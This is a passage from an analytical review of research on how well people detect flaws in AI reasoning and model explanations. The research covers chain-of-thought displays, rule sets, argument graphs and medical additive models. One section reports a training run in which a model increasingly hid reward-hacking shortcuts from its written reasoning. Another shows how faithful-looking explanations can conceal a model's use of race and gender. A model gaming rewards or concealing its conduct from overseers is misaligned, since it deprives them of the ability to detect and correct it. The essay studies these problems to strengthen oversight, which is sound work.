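Colour alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The idea of using colour came from *HoT* (2025), which describes an experiment on highlighting the facts that a chain of thought relies on. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes to judge each answer, and those who saw highlights took almost 25 per cent less time. They recognised more of the correct answers (84 per cent, against 79 per cent without highlights) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (55 per cent). Highlights seem to have made people more willing to accept an answer, which would have lowered scores in a test where nine solutions out of ten are wrong.

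Zhou's team also compared the formats separately for each kind of error and found no significant differences. The new formats usually scored higher, which the researchers took as a sign that the benefit extends across kinds of error. But with about 31 judgements per format for each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a format that helped people find wrong calculations but not missing steps.

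### Plans and subproblems

Adding structure to the reasoning itself may not help people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve mathematics problems, logic puzzles and factual questions in six styles. In the simplest style with reasoning, the model worked step by step. In others it made a plan first, split the problem into subproblems, or adapted a general template. Each of 50 participants then checked six solutions to one problem, one in each style, some of which contained a single error the researchers had planted.

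| Style | Wrong step identified | Correct solutions flagged | Chosen as overall favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common answer from five attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Simple steps did best in Lim and colleagues' experiment, while plain text did worst in Zhou's experiment with 125 students. But Lim and colleagues displayed the reasoning as separate steps that participants could select, so their simplest style resembles Zhou's stepwise text more than Zhou's paragraphs. Both experiments are consistent with people benefiting from clearly separated steps, and neither shows that they need much more structure than that.

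The comparison between styles doesn't isolate the effect of style, though, because each style came from a different prompt, so the length, the wording and the solution itself could all vary. Zhou's formats, by contrast, presented the same solution in different ways. An error may have been easier to see in one solution than in another. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the subproblem and template styles. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so they could compare a faulty solution with a correct one.

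The false-alarm rates are based on very few judgements. Each style received at most 50 judgements, split between faulty and correct solutions, so the 7.7 and 20.8 per cent in the table match two false alarms in 26 judgements and five in 24. That difference could easily be chance. The gap in localisation between simple steps and plans is too large to dismiss as chance, but where the errors were placed might explain it.

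People's opinions of the styles poorly predicted how well they found errors. The plan was the most popular style overall, but people who read plans found the wrong step only 57 per cent of the time. When asked which style made errors easiest to find, 13 people chose subproblems and 10 chose simple steps.

### The same argument as text or as a graph

A third experiment, reported in *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), used arguments instead of calculations and kept the content the same across formats. For each question, GPT-5.4 produced one argument map, a diagram with a box for each claim and arrows that mark it as supporting or opposing another claim. The researchers showed the map either as a graph or as text with headings and bullet points.

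Each of the 204 participants saw either graphs or text, and worked on either verbal or visual puzzles. For each of 15 questions, they gave an answer, read the model's reasoning and then answered again. For five of the questions, the researchers had told the model to argue for a wrong answer. In a sample of 60 such arguments, half drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, 43 per cent contained false or invented evidence, and 17 per cent left out something essential.

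The verbal puzzles included working out the order of seven objects from a set of clues. People who saw graphs followed wrong reasoning 14 percentage points less often than those who saw text, and were 13 points more likely to reject it and choose the right answer. The benefit came entirely from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 20 and 18 points.

On the visual puzzles, which asked people to complete a pattern of shapes, the graph made decisions worse. People who saw it rejected correct reasoning more often (by 19 points) and corrected wrong reasoning less often (by 23 points). Wang and colleagues suggest that a graph of abstract claims is badly suited to a task where people need to check the picture. People also spent less time on visual puzzles with the graph than with text (28 seconds, compared with 37), and they found the graph more satisfying and helpful. On verbal puzzles,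 the graph improved their decisions, but they found it less satisfying than text.

This supports a benefit from graph structure more strongly than Zhou's experiment does, because both versions came from the same map and the text was well organised. The graph did have other advantages. Its boxes held short phrases that expanded into full sentences when people pointed at them, and people could hide branches they didn't need. Alrabbaa and colleagues had found no clear difference between proofs shown as trees and as text, but their participants only had to understand a proof, not decide whether to believe it.

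The scoring measured flaw detection only indirectly. Participants did not have to identify the faulty claim, and they could ignore a bad argument because they had already solved the puzzle. Since the researchers assigned the formats at random, a similar share of each group should have solved it beforehand, so the difference between the groups still reflects the format's effect. The format may have worked partly by making people more suspicious. Among people who said they enjoy thinking hard, the graph reduced acceptance of wrong reasoning more, but it also increased rejection of correct reasoning more.

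### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors make scoring possible, but they may be easier to find than the errors models make on their own. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested software instead of people, reports that 67.1 per cent of the failed solutions it examined contained no false equation. The bathroom solution also contains none. Its mistake is the choice to divide by 10, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic, such as 60 ÷ 10 = 6, will approve it.

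The software in that study also treated the chain of arithmetic as a program. It changed one number in the problem, reran the written steps, and compared the result with the model's own answer to the changed problem. If the bathroom were 12 tiles wide, for instance, the faulty steps would give 72 square feet. A model that answered 60, the correct area, would not be following the steps it had written down. An overseer could do the same with pseudo-code, though none of the experiments with people tried this.

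Real chains of thought are also much longer than those in the experiments. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool for traces with dozens of steps or more than a hundred. The tool draws a diagram of which steps depend on which, checks facts against web searches, and uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from its premises. It marks failed steps in red, along with the links to later steps that rely on them.

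The researchers tested ReasonDiag's error detection on 13 reasoning traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, it flagged 80 per cent of the sentences that contained errors, but only 31 per cent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt flagged 66 per cent of the errors, and 43 per cent of its flags were right. Many of ReasonDiag's false alarms arose when it misjudged an early step and then also flagged the steps that depended on that one. An overseer who trusted ReasonDiag's flags would reject a lot of sound reasoning.

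The only evidence that the tool helps people is their own reports that it was useful. Sixteen participants tried it on two faulty traces and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. Chen and colleagues had no comparison group and did not report how many errors people found or how often they accepted a false alarm. Several participants struggled when there were many links, and one said that "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". The graphs in Zhou's experiment had at most seven steps, so they would not have had this problem.

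One participant's session suggests that a dependency diagram could help people notice when a model starts treating an uncertain claim as fact. The question was about a New York Yankees player's 1977 baseball statistics. Early in the trace, the model recalled some figures and wrote that it wasn't sure of them. Later steps repeated the figures as fact, although the model had found no new evidence. The participant noticed this by following the links back from the answer. Someone reading more than a hundred sentences in order could easily have forgotten the original doubt.

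Many overseers would not see a model's full reasoning. Chen's team found in March 2026 that the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users only a summary of it. Redrawing a summary as a graph can't help anyone find an error in a step the summary leaves out.

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) let people edit a model's reasoning with a tool that displays each step as a box. A user can mark a step as wrong, delete it and everything after it, or add a new step from which the model continues. In one example, a model counting the legs of the animals on a farm with 9 cows and 31 chickens correctly reached 98, then added two for the farmer. The user deleted that step, and the correction took less than 15 seconds.

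The study had 24 participants and used an older model, Llama 2. With the tool, 91.7 per cent of final answers to school mathematics problems were correct, compared with 74.8 per cent for people who could only read the reasoning and then accept it or ask for a new solution. On planning tasks, the figures were 92.0 and 68.0 per cent. Pather and colleagues also report much higher ratings for usability and trust, but they give no significance tests and no count of the errors people noticed or the sound steps people deleted.

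The improvement in final answers suggests that people found some errors, since they had to know what to change. It doesn't show that the display helped them find those errors, because the comparison group couldn't correct errors even when they saw them. The "graph" also had little structure. For an ordinary chain of thought, the tool links each step to the next, so the cows and the chickens appear in a single row of boxes instead of on separate branches.

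## Explanations that convince readers but omit the flaw

In the experiments with planted errors, people knew they were checking for mistakes, and most of the mistakes were in the text they were given. An overseer may have neither advantage. A bad rule can sound so reasonable that nobody examines it closely, and an explanation can leave out the flaw entirely. Most studies of these problems measured whether people accepted an explanation or trusted the model behind it, and only one counted how often people noticed an error.

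### When longer rules seem more plausible

Designers often assume that people find short rules more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) tested this by asking people which of two rules was more plausible, meaning more reasonable or more likely to be true. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The long rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print.

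A program had learned the rules from data on mushrooms, traffic accidents, city life and films. The two rules in each pair applied to about the same number of cases. The researchers chose subjects that people could understand without knowing whether a given rule was true, so participants had to rely on common sense. The table gives the correlation, from −1 to 1, between a rule's length and its plausibility. A positive number means that people preferred longer rules.

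| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgements | Correlation | Correlation after a quiz on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | not reported |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People significantly preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and they didn't significantly prefer shorter rules for any subject.

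One possible reason is that people misunderstood "and". In everyday English, "he invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both. A reader who takes a rule's conditions this way will think each new condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it actually covers fewer. The researchers therefore gave a second group a quiz that included rules with contradictory conditions. To pass, people had to realise that no case could meet both.

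Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, where the drop from 0.37 to 0.28 is small enough to be chance. The quiz eliminated 31 per cent of people for cities and 44 per cent for mushrooms, compared with 11 and 13 per cent for the original quiz. Those who remained may have been more careful in general, so the result for cities doesn't prove that misreading "and" caused the preference. The failure rates are also worrying because almost every rule that an overseer reads contains an "and".

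Fürnkranz and colleagues relate their results to the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 85 per cent said that she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

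P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller)

But preferring a longer rule need not be a mistake. The extra conditions are in the "if" part of the rule, and mushrooms that meet four conditions may be more or less likely to be edible than mushrooms that meet one. Experts sometimes have good reasons to want more detail. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight for every feature. Knowledge of the subject may also matter. Students in Allahyari and Lavesson's study found larger models easier to understand when the subject was labour, which they were expected to know about, but preferred smaller ones when it was contact lenses.

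A form that adds unnecessary conditions, such as a list of a decision tree's paths, might therefore look more convincing than an equivalent short formula. Extra conditions might also make a dangerous rule look safer. "If there is a car ahead, merge" is obviously reckless, but "if there is a car ahead, the road is dry and the exit is not next, merge" sounds carefully considered. The crowdsourcing experiments can't show whether people would be misled in this way, because participants did not have to check whether the rules were correct and the researchers did not deliberately include any bad ones.

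### Biases borrowed from psychology

In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) discuss twenty biases that might affect how people read rules. They chose biases related to factors such as a rule's length, the order of its conditions, its connectives and conflicts between rules. Nearly all the evidence comes from general psychology, and they call for experiments on machine learning itself. The table separates effects that researchers have tested on learned rules from the review's extrapolations.

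| Tendency | Possible effect on an overseer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding "and" | Longer rules seem to cover more cases | Tested on learned rules, with mixed results |
| Ignoring sample size | A rule based on a few cases seems as reliable as one based on many | Tested on learned rules and supported |
| Testing only cases that fit one's guess | Cases that would expose a bad rule go unexamined | Extrapolated from number puzzles |
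| Making fewer errors with counts than with percentages | "80 of 100 films" is easier to judge than "80 per cent" | Extrapolated from other judgements |

The test of sample size used the film rules. One rule was that English-language films are bad, which was true of 518 out of 995 films (52 per cent). The other was that English-language films released in 2010 are bad, which was true of 29 out of 55 (53 per cent). The difference of one percentage point is well within the margin of error, which is about 13 points for a sample of 55 films. When Fürnkranz and colleagues displayed such numbers, people tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films had no significant effect on their preference.

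This result also casts some doubt on the advice to use counts. The display showed both counts and percentages, but people still ignored how many films each rule was based on. No group saw only percentages, so counts may have helped a little.

The number puzzle in the table is Wason's 2-4-6 task. People see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule by proposing other sequences. The rule is that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "add two each time" will propose 3, 5, 7, hear that it fits, and grow more confident in the wrong rule. Proposing 1, 2, 10 would expose the mistake. An overseer who tests a driving rule only in situations where merging is safe would make the same error. The people who approved unsafe specifications after finding a plan that won made a similar one.

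### Explanations that leave out race and gender

A reader with none of these biases can still be misled if the explanation omits what matters. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) showed this with a model meant to help judges make bail decisions by predicting whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime if released.

They first asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which of 37 features such a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider whether a defendant had been in jail before or had missed a court date.

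The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. For example, it rated African American men who didn't pay rent as risky, but had no such rule for other defendants. The model was a rule set, so the researchers could show some students its actual rules. Others saw one of three explanations, also written as rule sets, which imitated the model's predictions using different features. Altogether, 41 students said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

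| Rules shown | Race and gender | Past jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

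The percentages imply groups of about ten people, so the difference between 70 and 88 per cent is only a person or two. The gap between the explanations that included race and gender and those that didn't is far too large to be chance. The students' comments also showed that most based their decision on whether they saw race and gender. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but this didn't prevent the effect.

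All four displays used the same logical form, and students who saw the objectionable features nearly always rejected the model. So students could catch the flaw from a rule set that included it. They may have been unusually alert, because the earlier survey had asked them which features to leave out. The study also had no acceptable model for comparison, so it can't show how often the students would have rejected a good one.

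The explanations could leave out race because other features are correlated with it. Lakkaraju and Bastani illustrate this with an extreme case. Suppose that a forbidden feature x₂ always has the same value as a permitted feature x₁. The model and its explanation might then be:

model: risky if x₂ ≥ 0

explanation: risky if x₁ ≥ 0

The explanation and the model agree on every case, so the explanation has perfect fidelity, yet it doesn't mention x₂, the feature that the model uses. The difference appears only when someone changes x₂ and leaves x₁ alone. An overseer has to test that change on the model itself, because the explanation's output would stay the same.

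They also prove a more general result about when such explanations exist. It uses three quantities:

- e is how often the model disagrees with its best possible explanation.
- r is how often the model disagrees with the best alternative that uses only acceptable features.
- a is the extra disagreement that results from explaining that alternative in acceptable terms.

There is then an explanation that looks acceptable and disagrees with the real model in at most e + 2r + a of cases. If e is 1 per cent, r is 0.5 per cent and a is zero, this misleading explanation has a fidelity of at least 98 per cent. The better the permitted features can substitute for the forbidden ones, the smaller r is and the easier it is to hide the problem.

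Letting people ask questions may help. Six of the original 47 students used an interactive version, which could answer questions such as how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable percentage. This solution also depends on the overseer knowing what to ask about, and many flaws are less obvious than racial bias in a bail model.

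### How an explanation can be 95 per cent accurate and miss every harmful case

The bail explanations gave nearly the same outputs as the model but for different reasons. An explanation can also give the wrong output in exactly the cases that matter. The faulty driving list from earlier merges whenever a car is ahead, even if the left lane is occupied. Suppose a program explains this model with the original, safe driving rule, and someone compares the two in 1,000 invented situations.

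| Situation | Cases | Faulty model | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane clear, with a car ahead or to the right | 300 | merge | merge |
| Left lane clear, with neither | 250 | stay | stay |
| Left lane occupied, no car ahead | 400 | stay | stay |
| Left lane occupied, car ahead | 50 | merge | stay |

The explanation matches the model in 300 + 250 + 400 = 950 cases, so its fidelity is 95 per cent. But the 50 cases where it differs from the model are the only dangerous ones. An overseer who read the explanation would see that its rule is safe and wrongly conclude that the car is too.

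If a share h of cases is harmful, an explanation can miss all of them and still have a fidelity of 1 − h. For example, an explanation that misses a failure occurring once in 1,000 cases can still have a fidelity of 99.9 per cent. Rare failures are often the ones overseers most need to catch, so high overall fidelity is little assurance that an explanation covers the failures that matter.

Measuring fidelity separately for dangerous situations helps only if the group is narrow enough. In the example, the explanation is right in 400 of the 450 cases with an occupied lane, or 89 per cent, which still seems high. The problem is obvious only in the other 50 cases, where the model merged into the occupied lane and the explanation is always wrong. Finding those cases requires examining the model's behaviour, because the explanation predicts that there are none.

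### Missing steps in a chain of thought

A chain of thought can also leave out something essential. For example, a driving system might write that a slow car is ahead, another car is close on the right, and moving left would avoid both, so it will merge left. Every statement may be true and relevant, but the system never checked whether the left lane was clear.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice gaps like this. They had a language model explain step by step whether the behaviour in 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, was acceptable. They left some explanations intact and edited others to remove a key step, add a contradiction or invent a detail. Each of 800 people saw one explanation and answered "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" They also rated how much they agreed with the verdict and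 whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Explanation | Said there was an error | Average agreement (1–7) | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Unlike Zhou and colleagues' experiment, this one had enough sound explanations to give a useful false-alarm rate. Comparing that rate with the hit rates gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.75 for missing steps, 1.51 for contradictions and 1.44 for invented details. People could tell explanations with missing steps from sound ones, but only about half as well as they could spot the other errors. Readers have to work out that a step is missing, whereas contradictions and invented details appear in the text.

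The figure for missing steps may be too pessimistic. People often leave out steps that seem too obvious to mention, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have seen the gaps this way. Also, the researchers asked about factual or logical errors, and someone could notice a gap without thinking of it as either. Two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8 per cent of the edited explanations, but they knew what kinds of error to look for.

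People who missed an error gave the explanation an average trust rating of 3.12 out of 7, almost as high as the ratings for sound explanations. Those who noticed the error gave an average of 1.99. People who already distrusted the system may have looked harder for errors, so this difference doesn't prove that noticing errors reduced trust.

When an explanation left out a step, 27.5 per cent of people both missed the error and gave a high rating for agreement or trust, compared with 14.5 per cent for contradictions and 13.0 per cent for invented details. This is mainly because more people missed the error when a step was left out. Among those who missed an error, the share who gave a high rating was roughly similar for all three kinds: 45 per cent for missing steps, 47 per cent for contradictions and 39 per cent for invented details.

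The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations by adding words such as "perhaps" or "clearly". People reported an error in 50.4 per cent of cautious explanations, 47.0 per cent of neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording makes people less likely to notice errors.

But these percentages seem to include the sound explanations, because the average for the three kinds of flawed explanation is about 58 per cent, which is higher than the figure for any of the tones. Part of the drop could therefore be a fall in false alarms. Confident wording may make people less willing to object to any explanation, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad. The effect was largest for missing steps, though, which suggests that people also caught fewer real errors. Since the wording changed people's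 judgements while the reasoning stayed the same, a fair comparison of logical forms has to keep tone constant.

Software had the same weakness. Six AI models checked the explanations, and all of them found missing steps harder to detect than the other errors. How the researchers phrased the request made a big difference:

| Request to the model | Missing steps found | Sound explanations flagged |
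|---|---|---|
| Look for errors in general | 31% | 20% |
| Look for errors from a list of types | 79% | 20% |
| Look for missing steps | 90% | 50% |

With the list of types, the model found many more gaps without raising more false alarms. When asked only about missing steps, it found a few more gaps but also rejected half of the sound explanations. A checklist might help human overseers too, although the experiment gave people only the general question.

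Missing steps are probably common in practice. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 review unedited explanations from the six models, omissions were the most frequent error for every model. Their exact frequency is less clear, because the researchers report omissions in roughly 56 to 68 per cent of the explanations but give one model an overall error rate of only 23 per cent. The higher figures may be percentages of all errors rather than of all explanations.

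### When leaving out detail helps

Every explanation leaves something out, and a complete one may be too long to use. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested two ways of simplifying an explanation in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*: removing details that make no difference to the decision, and grouping details that have the same effect. For example, if watery and muddy habitats both show that a flower needs water, the explanation can group them as "water or mud".

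In the study, 99 participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations. Some saw full explanations, and others saw explanations with details removed, grouped or both.

People who saw grouped explanations were significantly more accurate than people who saw full ones. People whose explanations were grouped and also had details removed were more accurate too, and they answered faster than people who saw full or only grouped explanations. The researchers attribute the extra speed to the removal of details. Removing details without grouping had no significant effect on accuracy, though only 15 people were in that group. The results are reasonable evidence that simplifying an explanation can make a rule easier to learn and apply.

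These findings don't show that simplification is safe for oversight. Participants were asked to apply the rules rather than judge them, and the researchers used harmless labels such as "has a scent" instead of "poisonous". Participants were also more accurate on cases that belonged to the category (82 per cent) than on those that didn't (70 per cent), whichever explanation they had seen.

The definition of "irrelevant" is the main difficulty. Saribatur and colleagues count a detail as irrelevant if the simplified rules give answers that match those of the original rules for every case in a chosen set. If all the flowers in the set have spiky leaves, the explanation doesn't need to mention spikes. But a detail that makes no difference in the chosen cases may matter in others.

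Suppose a faulty car checks the left lane only in dry weather:

merge if (L or not dry) and (A or R)

If it was dry in every recorded case, "dry" is irrelevant by this definition. Treating it as always true leaves "L and (A or R)", which is the original safe driving rule. The simplified explanation is correct for every recorded case and easier to read, but it no longer shows that the car will merge into an occupied lane when it rains. A designer who thinks of rain could avoid this by including rainy cases in the set.

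An earlier method, from *Omission-based Abstraction for Answer Set Programs* (Saribatur and Eiter, 2020), makes the opposite kind of mistake. It simplifies a program so that every solution of the original still has a counterpart, but the simplified version may also have solutions that the original doesn't. The method can detect these and restore the details whose removal caused them. If the program's solutions describe what the car might do, and the simplified version still mentions the left lane and merging, then a dangerous merge can't disappear from it. The overseer might see some dangers that aren't real, but for a safety check that is usually better than hiding a real one. The paper presents the method as a computational tool and doesn't test whether it helps people.

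### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

Information removed by simplification can be put back, but a chain of thought may omit information from the start. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, the training process had access to the model's written reasoning, which put direct pressure on what the model wrote there. The model sometimes engaged in reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to get a high score without doing the task properly. Google found that the share of these shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

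Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. An overseer who read only the reasoning could have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46.

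This was a single run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate throughout. This supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

Even a perfect reader of the reasoning would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts by the end, because the reasoning did not mention them. Presenting the same text as a graph or a set of rules would not have revealed them. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because it had evidence from outside the reasoning, including the solutions.

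## Flaws found by reading medical models

Doctors can also check a medical model against what they know about illness and treatment, and some have found dangerous patterns this way in models trained on data from real patients. The published accounts are case reports, which can show that an expert found a particular flaw in a model written in a particular form. Unlike the controlled comparisons of trees and weights, they have no second group reading another form, so they can't show which form works better.

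### The asthma rule

The best-known case began in the mid-1990s, when a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what happened. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the project also tested a less accurate program that learned if-then rules. One of its rules was:

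if the patient has a history of asthma, the risk of death is lower

The rule made no medical sense, but it described a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have denied asthma patients the care that had kept them alive.

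The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew of several ways to correct this, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks might contain. They instead chose logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature. It had learned the same pattern, but its weight for asthma was easy to change.

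Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalised additive model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project. The model had 46 features and 10 pairwise interactions, each with its own graph, and the asthma pattern appeared again.

| Form | How the pattern appeared | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | A rule linking asthma to lower risk | Delete the rule |
| Logistic regression | A negative weight for asthma | Set the weight to zero or make it positive |
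| Additive model with graphs | A graph in which asthma lowers the risk score | Remove the graph or redraw it |
| Neural network | Not visible | Retrain without asthma patients, or without the asthma feature |

Three forms therefore exposed the same flaw. But by 2015 the researchers had known about the asthma problem for some twenty years, so the graph only confirmed it. The case is good evidence that a readable model can expose a flaw that is hard to see in a neural network, but weak evidence for choosing one readable form over another.

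### Patterns missing from the rules

The additive model did lead to new discoveries. Its graphs showed that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease each also lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation. Nobody had recognised either problem in the 1990s. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a 2017 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, explains that the chest pain problem was missed because the rule-based system had not learned any rules about chest pain.

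Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the pneumonia data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. They found that a history of chest pain, the pattern that had been missed, reduced the odds of death by more than 30 per cent. Asthma, the famous pattern, reduced them by 20 per cent, and chronic lung disease by 18 per cent. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10 per cent, the risk would be about 7 per cent with a history of chest pain and 8 per cent with asthma.

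This points to an advantage of additive models. Every feature has its own term, so a strange effect can appear there, whereas a rule learner shows only the rules it selected. But that isn't always enough for people to notice a flaw. Logistic regression is also additive, and chest pain was one of the recorded features. If the 1990s model used that feature, a suspicious weight was probably visible and nobody noticed it. People in the apartment-price experiments also missed a mistake even though they could see the weights.

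An additive model can also be kept short by leaving out features. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) warns that this can hide bias. A model that leaves out a rare disease may remain accurate overall while predicting poorly for patients who have it. The same paper found that different additive models of the same data led to different conclusions about whether the data contained racial bias, so what a reader finds can depend on the training method as well as the logical form.

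Large models are harder to examine in full. Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each of three patients, they examined only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. That is a sensible way to explain three predictions, but they would have missed a dangerous term that affected other patients.

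### True patterns that are dangerous to use

The asthma rule reasonably described what happened to patients under the usual care. It became a flaw only because the hospital would have used it to decide who received that care. To catch a flaw like this, a reader has to know the model's purpose, and preferably also why the pattern exists.

The second question can be hard to answer. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo and Centanni, 2014) reports on 4,079 people with pneumonia, including 139 with asthma. Those with asthma were nine years younger on average and had less severe pneumonia when they arrived. If the same was true of the American patients with asthma, intensive care may not explain all of their lower risk. The additive model adjusts for age and many signs of severity, but it can't adjust for anything the hospitals didn't record.

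Lengerich and colleagues had better evidence in newer data from intensive care, which included treatments. High blood creatinine is a sign of kidney trouble, so the risk of death should rise with it. Instead, the risk was highest at 3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre and fell at higher levels. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. This supports the idea that treatment caused the fall, though the researchers say that only prospective studies could establish it. A reader with only the risk curve could have seen that the curve was strange, but could not have checked this explanation.

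### Doctors editing the curves

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a tool that lets people redraw the curves of an additive model. Two physicians on the research team used it with their colleagues. One worked on a model that used records of 26,564 patients to predict which children should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The other helped repair the pneumonia model.

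| Model | Pattern they flagged | What they changed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Risk peaked at a temperature of 96°F | Drew a straight line across the peak | Nothing in physiology makes 96°F worse than 95°F |
| Sepsis | Risk dipped at 103–104°F | Flattened the dip | Doctors might think these children healthier than they are |
| Sepsis | Risk fell when very low blood pressure fell further | Raised the risk at the lowest readings | A false alarm is safer than a missed case |
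| Pneumonia | Risk jumped between ages 86 and 87 | Made it rise gradually from 81 | Patients just below the jump might miss care |
| Pneumonia | Risk dropped after age 100 | Set it equal to that of slightly younger patients | No robust evidence that these patients are safer |
| Pneumonia | Asthma lowered risk | Removed the effect of asthma | Asthma patients might miss care |

The tool recalculated accuracy after every edit. Raising the predicted risk for the oldest pneumonia patients lowered accuracy by 0.0004 and produced two more false alarms among the 28 patients affected. *GAM Changer* (2021), an earlier paper on the tool, argues that this edit will probably make the model work better on new patients, but does not test this.

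Old records can't show whether such edits improve a model. They come from hospitals that gave asthma patients intensive care, so a model with the asthma effect removed may well fit them worse, even if it is safer to use. Another problem is that the sepsis records show which children received treatment, not which ones needed it. Wang and colleagues planned to follow the edited sepsis model in a large hospital, but their paper contains no results from patients treated with its help.

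Some edits may therefore have removed a true pattern. Caruana and colleagues thought the drop in risk after age 100 was probably a quirk of having so few patients that old, but they also mentioned that people who live so long may be unusually resilient. The physicians raised the risk anyway because they preferred to err on the side of giving care. The asthma edit may not have gone far enough, since it gave asthma patients an average risk, while Caruana and colleagues say these patients' risk without hospital care is much higher.

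Wang and colleagues also watched seven data scientists use the tool on a loan model, which gave a lower score to applicants with very little debt. Five of them thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing, but they disagreed on whether it was a flaw. Two of the five raised the score. One wanted the curve to run in a single direction and expected other features to account for inexperience, while the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third person left the pattern alone, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first. The list of suggested tasks had included raising the score, which may have encouraged the edits.

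Engineers have begun to edit models in a similar way. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes how to change the curves of features whose physical effects on ground movement are well understood.

### Twelve doctors and eight graphs

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested whether 12 doctors at a German university hospital agreed about a model's flaws. The researchers trained an additive model to predict deaths in intensive care and chose eight of its graphs. A team that included doctors judged that four followed medical knowledge and four went against it.

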